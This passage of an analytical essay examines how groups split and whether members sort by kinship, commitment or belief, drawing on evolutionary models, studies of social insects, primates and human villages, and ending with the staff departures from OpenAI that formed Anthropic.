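With no imitators it is 1. It falls to 0.6 when a quarter of the uncommitted copy the signal, 0.33 when half do and 0.14 when three quarters do. If the sacrifice that commitment requires is a fifth of the benefit, commitment stops spreading once two thirds of the uncommitted are imitators. Imitation tends to spread because imitators get the same help from colleagues as committed people do, without making the sacrifice.

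Biologists know this problem from "greenbeard" genes, which are hypothetical genes that give their carriers both a visible badge and a tendency to help others who wear it. A gene for the badge alone would do better still, because its carriers would receive help without giving any. Queller (2011), in *Expanded Social Fitness and Hamilton's Rule for Kin, Kith, and Kind*, places greenbeards under "kind selection", separate from selection through family ties. A signal lasts longer if it is harder for insincere people to send than for sincere ones. Leaving a secure job for an untested company is such a signal, while speaking warmly about safety in a job interview is easy for both groups.

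### The dispute over group selection

Wilson and Wilson, in *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology*, trace much of the disarray in their field to the 1960s, when most biologists rejected group selection. One objection from that period, that groups rarely differ enough for group selection to work, is still common. John Maynard Smith made this point in his 1964 "haystack" model by assuming that selfish members quickly eliminate altruists from any mixed group. Altruism could then survive only in groups made up entirely of altruists, and it was hard to see how such groups would form or stay that way.

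Cooper and Wallace reply that pure groups are unnecessary, as the two mixed groups in the table show. In their simulations, altruism can survive even when mutation keeps introducing selfish members, but only if groups either stay separate for several generations or form assortatively. It also depends on the group size and the ratio of benefit to cost. The objection is therefore a sound warning about random, short-lived groups, but it doesn't rule out altruism surviving in groups that last longer or form assortatively.

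The share of variance that must lie between groups may also be smaller than the simple models imply. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha, 2012) models altruists who cooperate once and continue only if enough of their group did the same. An altruist in a group with too few others bears the cost for only one round, while altruists in a group with enough of them benefit for the whole game. When the cost is a third of the benefit and the game has one round, rare altruists can spread only if at least 33% of the variance lies between groups. The paper's equation for large groups and weak selection gives a threshold of about 11% for 100 rounds and 7% for 1,000. These lower thresholds apply to conditional altruists, and people who stay committed whatever their colleagues do would still face the higher one.

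Another objection is that kin selection already explains everything group selection does. Kin selection is the spread of a trait through the help it gives to relatives, who tend to carry it too. Its central result, Hamilton's rule, is that altruism spreads if relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. This is the condition r² > c/b with relatedness in place of r². Frank shows that the replacement is exact in his models, which fits Goodnight's reading of relatedness described earlier. The Wilsons accept the overlap but, according to Scientific American, consider kin selection a special case of group selection.

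If both accountings give the same number, measuring how fast the trait spreads cannot decide between them. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's conversion between individual and group descriptions, described earlier, has the same consequence. The remaining dispute is about causes. For instance, Gildenhuys (2003), in *The Evolution of Altruism*, criticises how the philosopher Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson interpret their own group selection model. He denies that the model shows selection acting on groups, or that it is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend inside every group disappears or reverses in the total.

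The first term of the Price equation can indicate selection between groups even when groups have no effect on anyone. Suppose a trait makes its holder 20% more successful and does nothing for colleagues. Of the two groups of 100, the first grows to 116 and the second to 104, and the trait's overall share rises from 50% to 54.5%. The first term accounts for 36% of that rise, which is exactly r². It does so only because successful people were concentrated in one group. Frank notes that the mathematics works for almost any way of dividing a population, including divisions with no biological meaning.

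Biologists try to separate the two cases with contextual analysis. As Marín explains, this method regresses each individual's success on both their own trait and their group's average. In the altruism example, having the trait lowers a person's success by about 0.2, while going from a group with no altruists to one full of them raises it by about 1. In the example of the purely personal advantage, having the trait raises success by 0.2 and the group's average has no effect.

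The method needs many groups. With only a parent lab and a daughter lab, a regression can't separate the effect of having more committed colleagues from the effects of other differences between the two companies, such as funding, timing or product quality.

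## Do insect colonies sort their members when they split?

Honeybee colonies reproduce by splitting, and biologists can use DNA to tell which bees went where. Kinship theory predicts which workers should leave and which should stay, so honeybees are a good test of whether a motive to sort leads to sorting.

Rangel (2010) reports that when a colony divides, the old queen leaves the hive in a swarm with roughly two thirds of the workers, while the rest stay behind with one of her daughters as the new queen. The swarm gathers on a tree branch while it looks for a new home. "After-swarms" of workers and unmated young queens may follow.

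A honeybee queen mates with a dozen or more males, so her workers fall into many subfamilies, each with a different father. Male bees develop from unfertilised eggs and pass the same complete set of genes to every daughter. Workers with the same father therefore have a relatedness of 0.75, compared with 0.25 for half-sisters and 0.5 for a worker and her mother. On these figures, a worker should leave with her mother unless the new queen is her full sister.

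In practice the motive is weaker than this, because a colony rears several young queens and only a few will ever head a colony (Châline, Martin and Ratnieks, 2004, *Absence of nepotism towards imprisoned young queens during swarming*). Suppose a fraction s of the young queens are a worker's full sisters, and each young queen is equally likely to inherit the nest. The worker's expected relatedness to the winner is 0.25 + 0.5s, which exceeds 0.5 only if more than half of the young queens are her full sisters. If one in six is a full sister, the expected relatedness is only 0.33. On relatedness alone, most workers would gain from staying only if they could predict which queen will win, or could help a full sister win.

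When a colony splits, the share of workers that leaves seems close to what would be best for each worker's relatives. In *Optimal colony fissioning in social insects*, Rangel, Reeve and Seeley (2013) calculated that optimum as 76–77% and observed 72%, give or take four points. But that share of workers could leave without any sorting by kinship.

### Tests in honeybees

Juliana Rangel, Heather Mattila and Thomas Seeley tested for sorting in *No intracolonial nepotism during colony fissioning in honey bees* (2009). In three colonies that had swarmed, they ran paternity tests on the immature queens, a sample of the workers who stayed and a sample of those who left. If workers favour full sisters, those with a full sister among the immature queens should be more likely to stay than those without one. They found no evidence of this, though with only three colonies they could have missed a faint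 preference.

An earlier study, *Lack of kin recognition in swarming honeybees (Apis mellifera)* (Kryger and Moritz, 1997), concluded that some subfamilies are more inclined to swarm than others, though apparently not because of kinship. DNA fingerprinting of two colonies, with 21 and 24 subfamilies, showed that the mix of subfamilies in the first swarm differed significantly from the mix in the mother colony. If workers were following full sisters, the mix in the after-swarms should have differed from that in the first swarm, because after-swarms leave with young queens instead of the mother. But the two kinds of swarm did not differ significantly, and the average effect of kin recognition in the after-swarms was under 2%.

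A split can therefore sort bees by their genes even if no worker chooses to group with her relatives. Bees with the same father may react alike to whatever sets off a swarm.

The main claim of sorting by kinship comes from a study of the Asian honeybee, *Decision Making Plasticity of Swarming Honeybees (Apis cerana cerana)* (2009). Huang, Zeng and colleagues sampled 50 stayers and 50 leavers from each of three colonies and identified the fathers of the young queens. About half the workers leave in these swarms, so the samples can be used to estimate the sorting strength, r².

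| | Colony 39 | Colony 43 | Colony 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subfamilies | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| Young queens tested | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Stayers with a full sister among those queens | 29 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Leavers with a full sister among those queens | 3 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 14 of 50 |
| r² | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

If each worker had decided independently at random, r² would average about 0.01. But the bees may not decide independently, for the same reason that teammates in a company may not. If whole subfamilies left or stayed as units, and were about equal in size, chance alone would give an average r² of around 0.1. The r² for colony 58 is no higher than that. Huang and colleagues also report P < 0.001 for all three colonies, but the counts for colony 58 give a weaker result, with P about 0.005.

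Colony 43 had only one young queen available, because the other queen cells had already been destroyed. Her subfamily made up 31 of the 100 workers sampled, so if one subfamily was inclined to stay for some other reason, it could easily have been hers by chance.

Chance is a less plausible explanation for the three colonies together, because the young queens had seven different fathers and all seven subfamilies supplied more stayers than leavers. Huang and colleagues also criticise the earlier negative result because Kryger and Moritz put the first swarms back into their colonies, where the returning bees could have influenced the after-swarms. The Asian study is therefore a reason to repeat the test with more colonies, and to treat the negative result as better established for the western honeybee than for honeybees in general.

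However, full sisters of the first queen to emerge were no more likely to stay than full sisters of the other young queens. If workers were staying for the sake of a relative who would inherit the nest, their preference wasn't precise enough to single out the likely heir.

### Two kinds of wasp

Some wasp colonies have many egg-laying queens, so their workers can differ in both mother and father. This should give workers an even stronger reason to sort. *Lack of kin discrimination during wasp colony fission* (1998) looked for sorting in *Parachartergus*, one such wasp, using microsatellites, which are short repeated stretches of DNA that vary between individuals. It found no sign that the wasps favoured closer relatives when a colony divided.

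An Australian paper wasp, *Ropalidia plebeiana*, does seem to sort by kinship. Its colonies die out each autumn, and mated females, called foundresses, return in spring and settle in groups on the old combs. They then gnaw a comb into two or three pieces, and each piece becomes a separate colony. Tsuchida, Ishiguro and colleagues (2022), in *Nepotistic colony fission in dense colony aggregations of an Australian paper wasp*, followed 16 groups, averaging 17 foundresses each, as they divided into 37 smaller groups. They left one of the 16 out of the comparison because one of its pieces held a single foundress. In the rest, relatedness averaged 0.33 among foundresses on the same piece and 0.11 between foundresses on different pieces of the same old comb.

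The statistical test treats 35 new combs as independent cases although they came from only 15 old ones, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported P value of 0.0003 suggests. But the gap is large and in the direction kinship theory predicts.

Unlike honeybee workers, these foundresses may become queens themselves, and those who don't will work for whoever does. They also differ in what they need to recognise, because the foundresses on one comb come from more than one nest. Tsuchida and colleagues estimate that about 60% of them start the season with nestmates from the previous year, and suggest that a group may divide when the share of nestmates falls below that level. A wasp that could only tell former nestmates from strangers would therefore end up mostly with relatives, without having to distinguish full sisters from half-sisters. The study measured where the foundresses ended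 up, not how they recognised each other, so this is an inference.

### What can workers recognise?

Members who want to sort also need to know who is who. Suppose half of a group has some trait, the group splits evenly, and everyone tries to join the side that matches their own type. If each person or insect ends up on the wrong side with probability e, the sorting strength is

r² = (1 − 2e)²

Perfect recognition gives an r² of 1. An error rate of 10% reduces it to 0.64, a rate of 25% to 0.25, and a rate of 40%, which is still better than guessing, to 0.04. Every member in this example is as keen as possible to sort, so all of the loss comes from recognition errors.

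Insects recognise each other largely by smell, using waxy chemicals on the surface of the body called cuticular hydrocarbons. *Strength surpasses relatedness* notes that these chemicals differ between honeybee patrilines, or subfamilies with one father, so bees have a possible cue, though it may be of little use in a crowded nest. The title of a study of the ant *Formica exsecta* gives its main result: *Weak patriline effects are present in the cuticular hydrocarbon profiles of isolated Formica exsecta ants but they disappear in the colony environment*. Most researchers now accept, according to the same paper, that social insects use cues that identify members of their colony rather than cues that reveal degrees of kinship within it. A shared colony odour helps keep out strangers, but it hides the differences that workers would need for sorting.

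Natural selection may also work against better recognition. *Strength surpasses relatedness* gives two reasons to expect little favouritism. Workers that favoured their own subfamilies would spend time on rivalry instead of foraging, and the whole colony would suffer. Selection also tends to erode the variety of cues. An individual with a common odour meets more colony members who accept it as kin, so it gets more help and the odour becomes still more common. Eventually colony members smell too alike for odour to identify relatives.

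These explanations fit how workers behave when they have other chances to favour a full sister. During swarming, workers hold some young queens inside their cells, and Châline and colleagues found no favouritism towards full sisters among these queens. If a queen dies suddenly, workers choose ordinary larvae to raise as replacements. Withrow and Tarpy (2018), in *Cryptic "royal" subfamilies in honey bee (Apis mellifera) colonies*, divided six colonies so that some parts had no queen, then genotyped 512 of the replacement queens and 552 workers. On average, 40% of a colony's new queens came from subfamilies that did not appear among the workers sampled.

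The choice of larvae was far from random, but it didn't follow kinship. Workers may be responding to some quality of larvae from these rare subfamilies, or the larvae may be better at attracting food and care. In either case, workers of every subfamily could detect the cue, whereas favouring full sisters would require each worker to compare a larva with herself.

Poor recognition and weak motive would both lead to little sorting, so the honeybee evidence can't distinguish between them. Together with the wasp evidence, however, it suggests that a motive to sort is not enough, and that members must also be able to recognise the relevant trait when the group splits. Villagers usually know who their relatives are, so they can recognise the trait they need to split along family lines. Safety commitment is harder to observe than kinship, so recognition remains a problem for colleagues choosing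 whom to take with them.

### How colonies come to differ without choice

Many ant species start new colonies by budding, in which queens and workers leave together to set up a nest nearby. Fernández-Escudero, Seppä and Pamilo (2001), in *Dependent colony founding in the ant Proformica longiseta*, watched this happen over a few days. A specialised group of workers carried brood, adult workers and queens to the new nest, which received on average 23% of the parent nest's workers. Each bud had either one or two queens or pupae that would become queens, but never both. The carried adult workers did not choose their new colony by walking to it, so any genetic difference between them and the workers left behind could reflect which ants the carriers happened to pick up.

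The small number of queens matters more in the long run, because the queens' offspring eventually replace the original workers. *The genetic structure of swarms and the timing of their production* reports that new swarms of neotropical wasps also have few queens, and that relatedness within swarms varies. These queens are seldom the mothers of the workers who accompany them. So the colony's genetic make-up can change a great deal as those workers die, even if they were a fair sample of the parent colony.

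Budding doesn't always raise relatedness inside a nest. In *Formica* ants, relatedness may fall sharply, particularly if the departing queens have mated with males from outside the colony (Dekoninck 2014). Genetic differences can still build up at a larger scale. *Genetic clusters and sex-biased gene flow in a unicolonial Formica ant* sampled 58 nests in three populations of wood ants and found hidden genetic clusters within each population, with positive relatedness among members of the same cluster. The paper suggests budding as one possible cause, together with mating inside the nest and accepting daughters as new queens.

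Army ants would be a useful test, because they too reproduce by fission and their queens mate with many males. *The Evolution of Extreme Polyandry in Social Insects* compares paternity across nine species. In theory, workers in these colonies have the same reason to sort as honeybee workers, but paternity counts alone don't show whether they do.

Groups from the same colony can also diverge after they separate. *Influence of Queen and Diet on Nestmate Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Differentiation* (2009) divided colonies of an ant that founds new nests by fission, leaving some groups without a queen. The groups' chemical profiles already differed after five days. Aggression between former nestmates then increased until day 20, when the researchers could no longer reunite them. Groups without queens also became aggressive towards each other if they had eaten different diets. Someone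 who first tested these ants on day 20 might wrongly conclude that the groups had been incompatible before the split.

### Moving as a group

Repeated budding can create large differences between groups even if every bud is a random sample of its parent. If groups keep forming according to the earlier founder formula, with k founders and a probability φ that two of them share a parent group, and there is no selection or later migration, the between-group share F settles at

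F = 1 / [k − φ(k − 1)]

With ten founders drawn from ten different groups, F stays at 0.10. If φ is 0.9, so that most founders come from the same parent group, F rises to 0.53. If all the founders always come from one parent group, F gradually approaches 1, reaching about 0.41 after five rounds if the groups start out identical.

A high F helps cooperation only if cooperative groups can outgrow others. In 2006 the evolutionary biologists Andy Gardner and Stuart West examined this problem in a model of budding. When individuals stay close to home, cooperators have more relatives nearby to help, but those relatives also compete for the same space and food. In the simplest models, the two effects cancel exactly. Budding can prevent this cancellation because group members stay together while moving away from the relatives they would otherwise compete with.

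Rolf Kümmerli and colleagues tested the idea in 2009 with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Cooperative cells release iron-collecting molecules that neighbouring cells can also use, while cheats use them without making any. Dispersal in groups favoured the cooperators, even though the bacteria did not choose which cells they moved with. Limited dispersal did not, because it increased competition among relatives as well as relatedness.

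The distance a group moves therefore matters, as well as who is in it. An ant bud that settles beside its parent nest keeps its members together but still competes with close relatives, so it gets only part of the advantage the bacteria had.

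## Do human bands and villages sort their members when they split?

From the 1960s, the geneticist James Neel and his colleagues argued that villages divide along family lines, and that these splits explain part of the genetic difference between neighbouring villages. Their main evidence came from the Yanomama, an Amazonian people who had relatively little contact with Europeans. The Yanomama garden as well as hunt, so their villages are only a rough guide to the foraging bands in which people lived for most of human history.

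Smouse, Vitzthum and Neel (1981), in *The Impact of Random and Lineal Fission on the Genetic Divergence of Small Human Groups*, calculated how much two daughter villages should differ genetically if a village divided at random, then compared the result with three Yanomama splits. Two of the splits were hostile, as Yanomama splits typically are, and the daughter villages exchanged very few genes afterwards. Both pairs differed far more than random fission could plausibly explain. The third split was unusually friendly, and the two villages, which went on exchanging genes freely, differed not much more than chance would produce.

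For the hostile splits, Smouse and colleagues report that division along family lines cut the village's effective size at fission by a factor of four. Effective size here means the number of people who, if drawn at random, would typically differ from the parent village as much as the real daughter village does. Suppose 30% of a very large village carry some gene variant, and 80 people leave at random. The variance of the leavers' share is

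p(1−p)/n = 0.3 × 0.7 / 80 = 0.0026

so their share typically misses 30% by about 5 percentage points. If the effective size is only a quarter of 80, the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 / 20, or 0.0105, and the typical miss is about 10 points. Eighty people have left, but they are as unrepresentative as 20 people chosen by lot.

This happens because relatives carry many of the same variants. If n people leave in blocks of m, with an average relatedness of R inside each block and none between blocks, their effective size is

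n / [1 + (m−1)R]

A factor of four therefore requires blocks of about seven full siblings, or about 13 people related as closely as half-siblings.

With one friendly split and two hostile ones, it is hard to tell how much of the contrast between them arose at the split and how much arose later. Hostility may make people sort themselves by family, since a quarrel forces everyone to take a side. But the two villages from the friendly split may also have started out different and then mixed. If each village draws 10% of every new generation from the other, the gap between them shrinks by a fifth per generation. After three generations, only about 26% of the original between-village variance is left, which is enough to cancel a fourfold excess over chance.

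Even strong sorting by family leaves most genetic variation inside villages. In *Group competition, reproductive leveling and the evolution of human altruism*, Bowles gives estimates for the Yanomama in which differences between villages make up 2.7% of the genetic variance within a small local cluster, 8.4% within a dialect group and 13.7% across the entire population. Under the rough condition from earlier, that a costly trait spreads if r² exceeds c/b, the benefit of altruism would have to exceed about 37, 12 or 7 times its cost, respectively, for it to spread.

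Geneticists later restudied the Yanomama with newer markers and larger samples. Markers on the ordinary chromosomes, which people inherit from both parents, confirmed that fission had produced substantial genetic differences among villages. The later studies gave less support to Neel and his colleagues' conclusion that ties through fathers were particularly important. Y chromosomes pass from father to son and mitochondrial DNA passes from mother to child, so comparing them can show whether men related through their fathers had split off as units. Such splits alone did not explain the patterns, which also reflected village movements, migration between villages and the marriage of some men to several wives.

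### Households as the baseline

A family that stays together makes a daughter village more closely related than chance would, even if the family doesn't care who else comes along. Take a household of two unrelated parents and three children. Of its ten pairs, nine have a relatedness of 0.5 and one has zero, so the average is 0.45. If a large village divided by tossing a coin for each such household, the formula above gives a reduction in effective size by a factor of 2.8. A good part of a fourfold reduction could therefore arise without anyone choosing to follow their wider kin. (The figure would be lower in a village where most households are already related to each other, because members of one household would then stand out less.)

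The anthropologists whose 2014 review traced most human fissions to political conflict therefore used a stricter null model, in which nuclear families and extended households stay whole and join one side or the other at random. They compare real splits with this baseline using a lineage assortment index. The index is near zero if people in the new groups are about as closely related as they would be if households had been grouped at random. It is near one if the split makes relatedness within the new groups as high as possible, for instance when a lineage divides cleanly into its branches.

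Real splits fall at both ends of this scale. When two Ache villages in Paraguay split, their index values were indistinguishable from zero in simulations. A split among the Piaroa of Venezuela scored close to one. An index of zero means there is no sign of a preference for kin beyond the household. The daughter villages can still differ genetically, because moving whole households creates some difference. Households matter here for the same reason as the teams of five in the imaginary lab of 150.

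How groups split depends partly on how a society defines a group. *Was descent in Neolithic and Bronze Age Europe patrilineal or bilateral?* (Guyon, Heyer and Chaix, 2025) draws on the anthropologist John Barnes's contrast between two kinds of society that trace descent through fathers. Among peoples such as the Tiv and the Tallensi in Africa, descent groups split often and along the father's line. Among the Chimbu and the Huli of the New Guinea Highlands, splits are rarer and harder to predict, and don't follow lines of descent. A new group may simply be the followers of a "big man", a leader who earned his position instead of inheriting it. Some societies in each region, however, resemble those in the other.

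Guyon, Heyer and Chaix treat the New Guinean kind of split as random in their simulations. This is reasonable for studying Y chromosomes but would be a poor assumption for studying opinions, because people who follow the same leader may well agree about something, even if they are no more closely related than the people they leave behind.

Relatives can also move together between existing villages. The anthropologist Alan Fix described a lineal effect among the Semai of Malaysia, whose settlements merge as well as split, and went on to study migration by groups of kin. A group of relatives is a much less representative sample than the same number of strangers. By the formula above, ten migrants with an average relatedness of 0.5 count as about two random people. Migration usually makes villages more alike, but the arrival of relatives can make a village genetically less like its neighbours.

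### Family and friendship in other primates

Many monkeys live in groups where females stay for life and males move away, so a split is a female's one chance to change her companions. On Cayo Santiago, an island off Puerto Rico where people feed a colony of rhesus macaques, researchers found that maternal families tended to break up once their members were, on average, less closely related than first cousins. *Consequences of group fission for the patterns of relatedness among rhesus macaques* (Widdig, Nuernberg and colleagues, 2006) added genetic data on fathers for two splits on the island. In both, maternal half-siblings made up a larger share of the pairs in the new groups than in the parent group. Paternal half-siblings also tended to stay together in what remained of one parent group, but Widdig and colleagues could not tell whether the animals chose this or whether it followed from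 the existing family structure.

When a group of wild rhesus macaques in northern Pakistan divided, however, a random split would have produced the observed genetic difference more than 70% of the time. Demography probably explains the contrast with Cayo Santiago, where the population was growing fast and the maternal families were genetically distinct. In a slow-growing group with many small families, or one where few males father the young, a split by maternal family mixes genes almost as thoroughly as a random one.

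Kinship also competes with other reasons for choosing a side. Van Horn, Buchan and colleagues (2007), in *Divided destinies*, followed 81 adult female savannah baboons through four splits. Maternal relatives, paternal relatives and close companions all influenced some of the females, but their relative importance varied between splits. Females often stayed with close maternal kin who outranked them, even when they could have gained status by joining the other group.

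Wakeford and Cords (2025) compared several of these influences at once in *Social ties drive post-fission group choice in blue monkeys*. They studied five splits in a Kenyan forest between 2008 and 2019, using records of which females had groomed and rested together in the two years before each split. Pairs with consistently strong ties were more likely to stay together. Close relatives were likely to stay together only if they faced a similar risk of infanticide. New males sometimes kill infants, so females who were pregnant or had young infants tended to join the group that kept the familiar resident male, even when this meant leaving relatives.

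Of 101 pairs of related females, 76 (75%) stayed together. Much of this would be expected by chance, because the larger daughter group took 76% of the females and young on average. With that split, two animals choosing at random would end up together about 63.5% of the time (0.76² + 0.24²). Related females stayed together only about 12 percentage points more often than that.

Following a leader can be hard to distinguish from following one's family. In *Social patterns underlying a new group formation in olive baboons*, Feder, Strum and Silk (2025) describe how a high-ranking male, Yohan, left his group for a neighbouring one, where several females joined him in two waves. He and five of these females later formed a new group. Feder and colleagues found no sign that other females had driven them out. Yohan had fathered most of the females' current offspring, the females had groomed most with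 the companions they later lived with, and the five included close relatives. The list of who left would therefore look much the same whether Yohan, family ties or friendships had mattered most.

African elephants show a milder version of this sorting. *The ties that bind* (Archie, Moss and Alberts, 2006) found that adult females stayed with their closest maternal relatives when their groups separated for hours or days. Because the groups soon reunited, these separations are not fission in the sense used here.

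Genetic evidence suggests that chimpanzees split permanently only about once every 500 years, according to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026). The split it describes occurred at Ngogo in Uganda, where two clusters of one very large community began to avoid each other in 2015. Several adult males who may have linked the clusters had died the year before, and the male hierarchy was changing. By 2018 the clusters had become separate groups of 83 and 107 animals. Over the next six years, researchers documented the smaller group killing seven adult males and 17 infants from the larger one.

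Researchers don't yet know what role kinship played in the split at Ngogo. Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026) quotes an outside researcher, Wilson, who suggests that family ties, the ages of the males or competition for food may have shaped the alliances. Aaron Sandel, who led the study, says his team is still investigating these possibilities. Chimpanzees have no ideology, so a community can divide into lasting enemies without one. If two human groups hold different beliefs after a bitter split, those beliefs may have caused the split or had little to do with it.

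### A hundred generations of splitting by family

Splits along family lines can have large effects over a long period, but only under certain conditions. In *Patrilineal segmentary systems provide a peaceful explanation for the post-Neolithic Y-chromosome bottleneck*, Guyon, Guez and colleagues (2024) try to explain why Y-chromosome diversity fell sharply in many parts of the world around 3,000 to 5,000 years ago, while mitochondrial DNA diversity did not. An earlier model had attributed the drop to warfare in which whole groups of related men died out.

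Guyon and colleagues simulated 1,500 people in five villages, each with three groups that traced descent through fathers. The villages grew by 1% per generation, and women moved between them more than men did. A group split in two when it passed 150 members, if three generations had passed since its last split. In some runs the men divided at random, and in others the most closely related men stayed together. The simulations also varied whether all groups had the same tendency to grow. When tendencies differed, each daughter group inherited its parent's with some random change.

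The table gives the factor by which male effective size had fallen within villages after 100 generations. Over this longer period, effective size is the size of an idealised, randomly breeding population with the same diversity.

| Conditions | Random fission | Lineal fission |
|---|---|---|
| All groups have the same tendency to grow | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Some groups tend to grow faster | 3.70 | 21.10 |
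| Same tendency to grow, with 15% of men killed each generation | 2.14 | 8.03 |
| Faster-growing groups and killing | 2.74 | 24.77 |

Lineal fission on its own made no difference. When all groups had the same tendency to grow, only about 25 died out in 100 generations, compared with about 100 when some tended to grow faster, so the differences that the splits created had few consequences. Unequal growth on its own had a moderate effect. The two together had a very large effect, because each group then had a distinctive set of Y chromosomes, which spread if the group flourished and were unlikely to survive elsewhere if it died out.

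The Y chromosomes in this model spread because they happen to be in groups that grow, though they do nothing to help those groups grow. The effect also depends on groups passing on their success. If a daughter group's growth were unrelated to its parent's, a male line would have to land in a growing group by chance after every split to keep spreading.

The effect was also slow. With lineal fission, unequal growth and no killing, male effective size had fallen by a factor of only 1.36 after 20 generations, or about 500 years. Letting 2% of men move between villages each generation made the fall noticeably smaller. The size of the effect also depends on how it is measured. When Guyon and colleagues estimated past population sizes from the men alive at the end of the simulation, pooling all five villages, the fall was 2.8-fold with lineal fission and 1.6-fold with random fission. Lineal fission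 still produced the larger fall, but the gap was much narrower.

### Splitting over belief

When a village splits by family, the new groups differ in most genes only as a by-product, because nobody can see the genes. Bowles argues that this isn't true of behaviour, which people can observe and use to choose their companions.

He works this out for a leader who takes half of a very large village with him. A share p of the villagers has some trait. Each time the leader chooses a companion, with probability r he knows enough to pick someone of his own type, and otherwise he picks blindly. If he has the trait himself, its share in his group exceeds p by r(1−p). If he lacks it, the share falls short of p by rp. The group that stays behind differs from p by the same amount in the other direction. A randomly chosen leader has the trait with probability p, so the expected variance between the two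 groups is

p × [r(1−p)]² + (1−p) × [rp]² = p(1−p)r²

Divided by the total variance, this is r², the sorting strength. Setting this variance equal to the chance variance, p(1−p)/n, gives an effective size of 1/r². A leader who recognises his own type 10% of the time produces as much difference as random departures would in a group of 100. At 22%, the equivalent group has about 20 people, which matches the hostile family split in the example of 80 leavers. A leader who chooses directly on a trait therefore needs only slight knowledge of it to sort people as strongly as kinship does.

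Leaders differ widely around this average. If 30% of the village has the trait, the expected share of variance between the groups is about 2.3r² when the leader has it and 0.43r² when he doesn't. A leader from the minority produces more than five times as much sorting because, without it, most of his companions would be of the other type.

Bowles gives the choice to one leader, which sets aside a problem he raises himself. Turning someone away can be a burden on the person who does it, while everyone in the group benefits. Members may therefore leave it to each other, so the group may select rather little even if they all want to be selective.

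A split among the Hopi of Arizona shows how hard it is to measure sorting by belief in a real village. Oraibi (also spelled Orayvi) is the oldest continuously inhabited village in North America, according to the American Museum of Natural History's *Hopi Research*. In 1906 half its people left. They were a faction called the "hostiles", who opposed United States government policies, especially the compulsory education of their children in white schools. The more cooperative "friendlies" drove them out a day and a half after the Snake Dance ceremony, as the anthropologist Peter Whiteley recounts in Live Science's *Why North America's Oldest Colony Split Up*.

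The hostiles founded the village of Hotevilla. Some of them soon returned to Oraibi, then left again and founded the village of Bacavi in 1909. The result of comparing leavers with stayers would depend on the year, since Bacavi's founders would count as leavers, then as stayers and then as leavers again.

On the traditional account, the Orayvi split sorted people almost purely by conviction. "Traditional" Hopis separated from "progressives", and each side got its own village. Some anthropologists have argued instead that the split was a "flight of the landless", in which competition for farmland and other resources sorted people. *Orayvi Revisited* (Levy 1992) examines the split through social stratification and challenges the common view of the Hopi as egalitarian and cooperative.

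Whiteley's *Deliberate Acts: Changing Hopi Culture Through the Oraibi Split* offers a third explanation, which follows what the Hopi told him. It argues that religious and political leaders from both factions planned the split together to bring down a ritual order they considered corrupt. Whiteley lived in Bacavi for 14 months in 1980 and 1981, and drew on oral accounts as well as documents from the time of the split. If he is right, the public quarrel between friendlies and hostiles was partly a means of carrying out the plan. The leaders would have had convictions, but not necessarily opposite ones, and many of their followers may simply have gone with them.

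These accounts make different predictions about who left. If the split was over opinions about the government, people with the same views should have ended up together even when they came from different families. If it was over land, the leavers should have come mainly from households with poor fields. Kinship complicates both predictions. The Hopi trace descent through mothers, and a married man traditionally lived in his wife's household while keeping his ties to his mother's. If his wife's family and his mother's family took opposite sides, he had to break with one of them, whatever he thought about schools.

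Testing the predictions requires a list of who lived where. In *The Orayvi split* (2008), Whiteley reconstructs the exact population of the village in 1906 from a range of census sources. He also examines land records and how kinship worked with the village's "houses" and ritual societies, and he criticises earlier scholars for neglecting the archives. According to Live Science, he concludes that the ceremonies no longer held the village together while outside pressure was deepening its divisions. The earlier book has a different emphasis, but the two are compatible because leaders are more likely to plan a break when the institutions that unite a village are already failing.

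Records of this kind can show whether households stayed whole and whether the leavers had less land. They are less useful for learning what people believed, because "hostile" and "friendly" were the names of the two sides. A man who left with his wife's relatives would count as a hostile whatever his own opinions were, so the fact that the hostiles left together is weak evidence of how well the split sorted people by conviction. Better evidence would be what individual villagers thought before they had to choose a side.

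## Who left OpenAI and other AI labs, why, and where did they go?

People who leave AI labs often explain themselves the same day in a post or an essay, whereas nobody recorded what most Hopi villagers thought before the split of 1906. These explanations from AI lab leavers are useful, but many come from people with a stake in being believed, such as a founder who is hiring or an employee who owns shares. The companies have a stake too. It helps to know who gave each reason, when, and what else was happening at the time.

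### The split that produced Anthropic

OpenAI's 29 December 2020 announcement of Dario Amodei's departure reads as friendly. The company thanked him, wished his co-founders well and said their new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Amodei had told employees at a meeting that month that both sides shared the goal of safe AI.

People left OpenAI over several months. *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* first listed Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann. It later added Daniela Amodei, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell, whose LinkedIn profiles put their exits in December, January and February. The size of Anthropic's founding group so depends on the cut-off date, and AI Business counted eleven people in all. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, left in the same period but founded a non-profit, the Alignment Research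 Center, instead of joining Anthropic.

Dario Amodei's explanation has grown harsher over time. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he describes a group who trusted each other and wanted to work together. They believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that the models would also need work on safety. Daniela Amodei had given a similarly mild account in 2022, quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*. She said they wanted to bring the group together for a focused research bet on steerable, interpretable and reliable AI.

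By 2025 Dario Amodei was saying he had lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, who made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases themselves (The Decoder). In June 2026 he told Bloomberg there was no point in arguing with people whose vision you don't share and whom you don't trust (Business Today, 2026).

In 2020 he had reason to be polite because the leavers were negotiating the terms of their exit. By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for customers, staff and investors, which gave him reason to be harsh. Anthropic also had an internal brand strategy of presenting itself as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin that To Vima republished.

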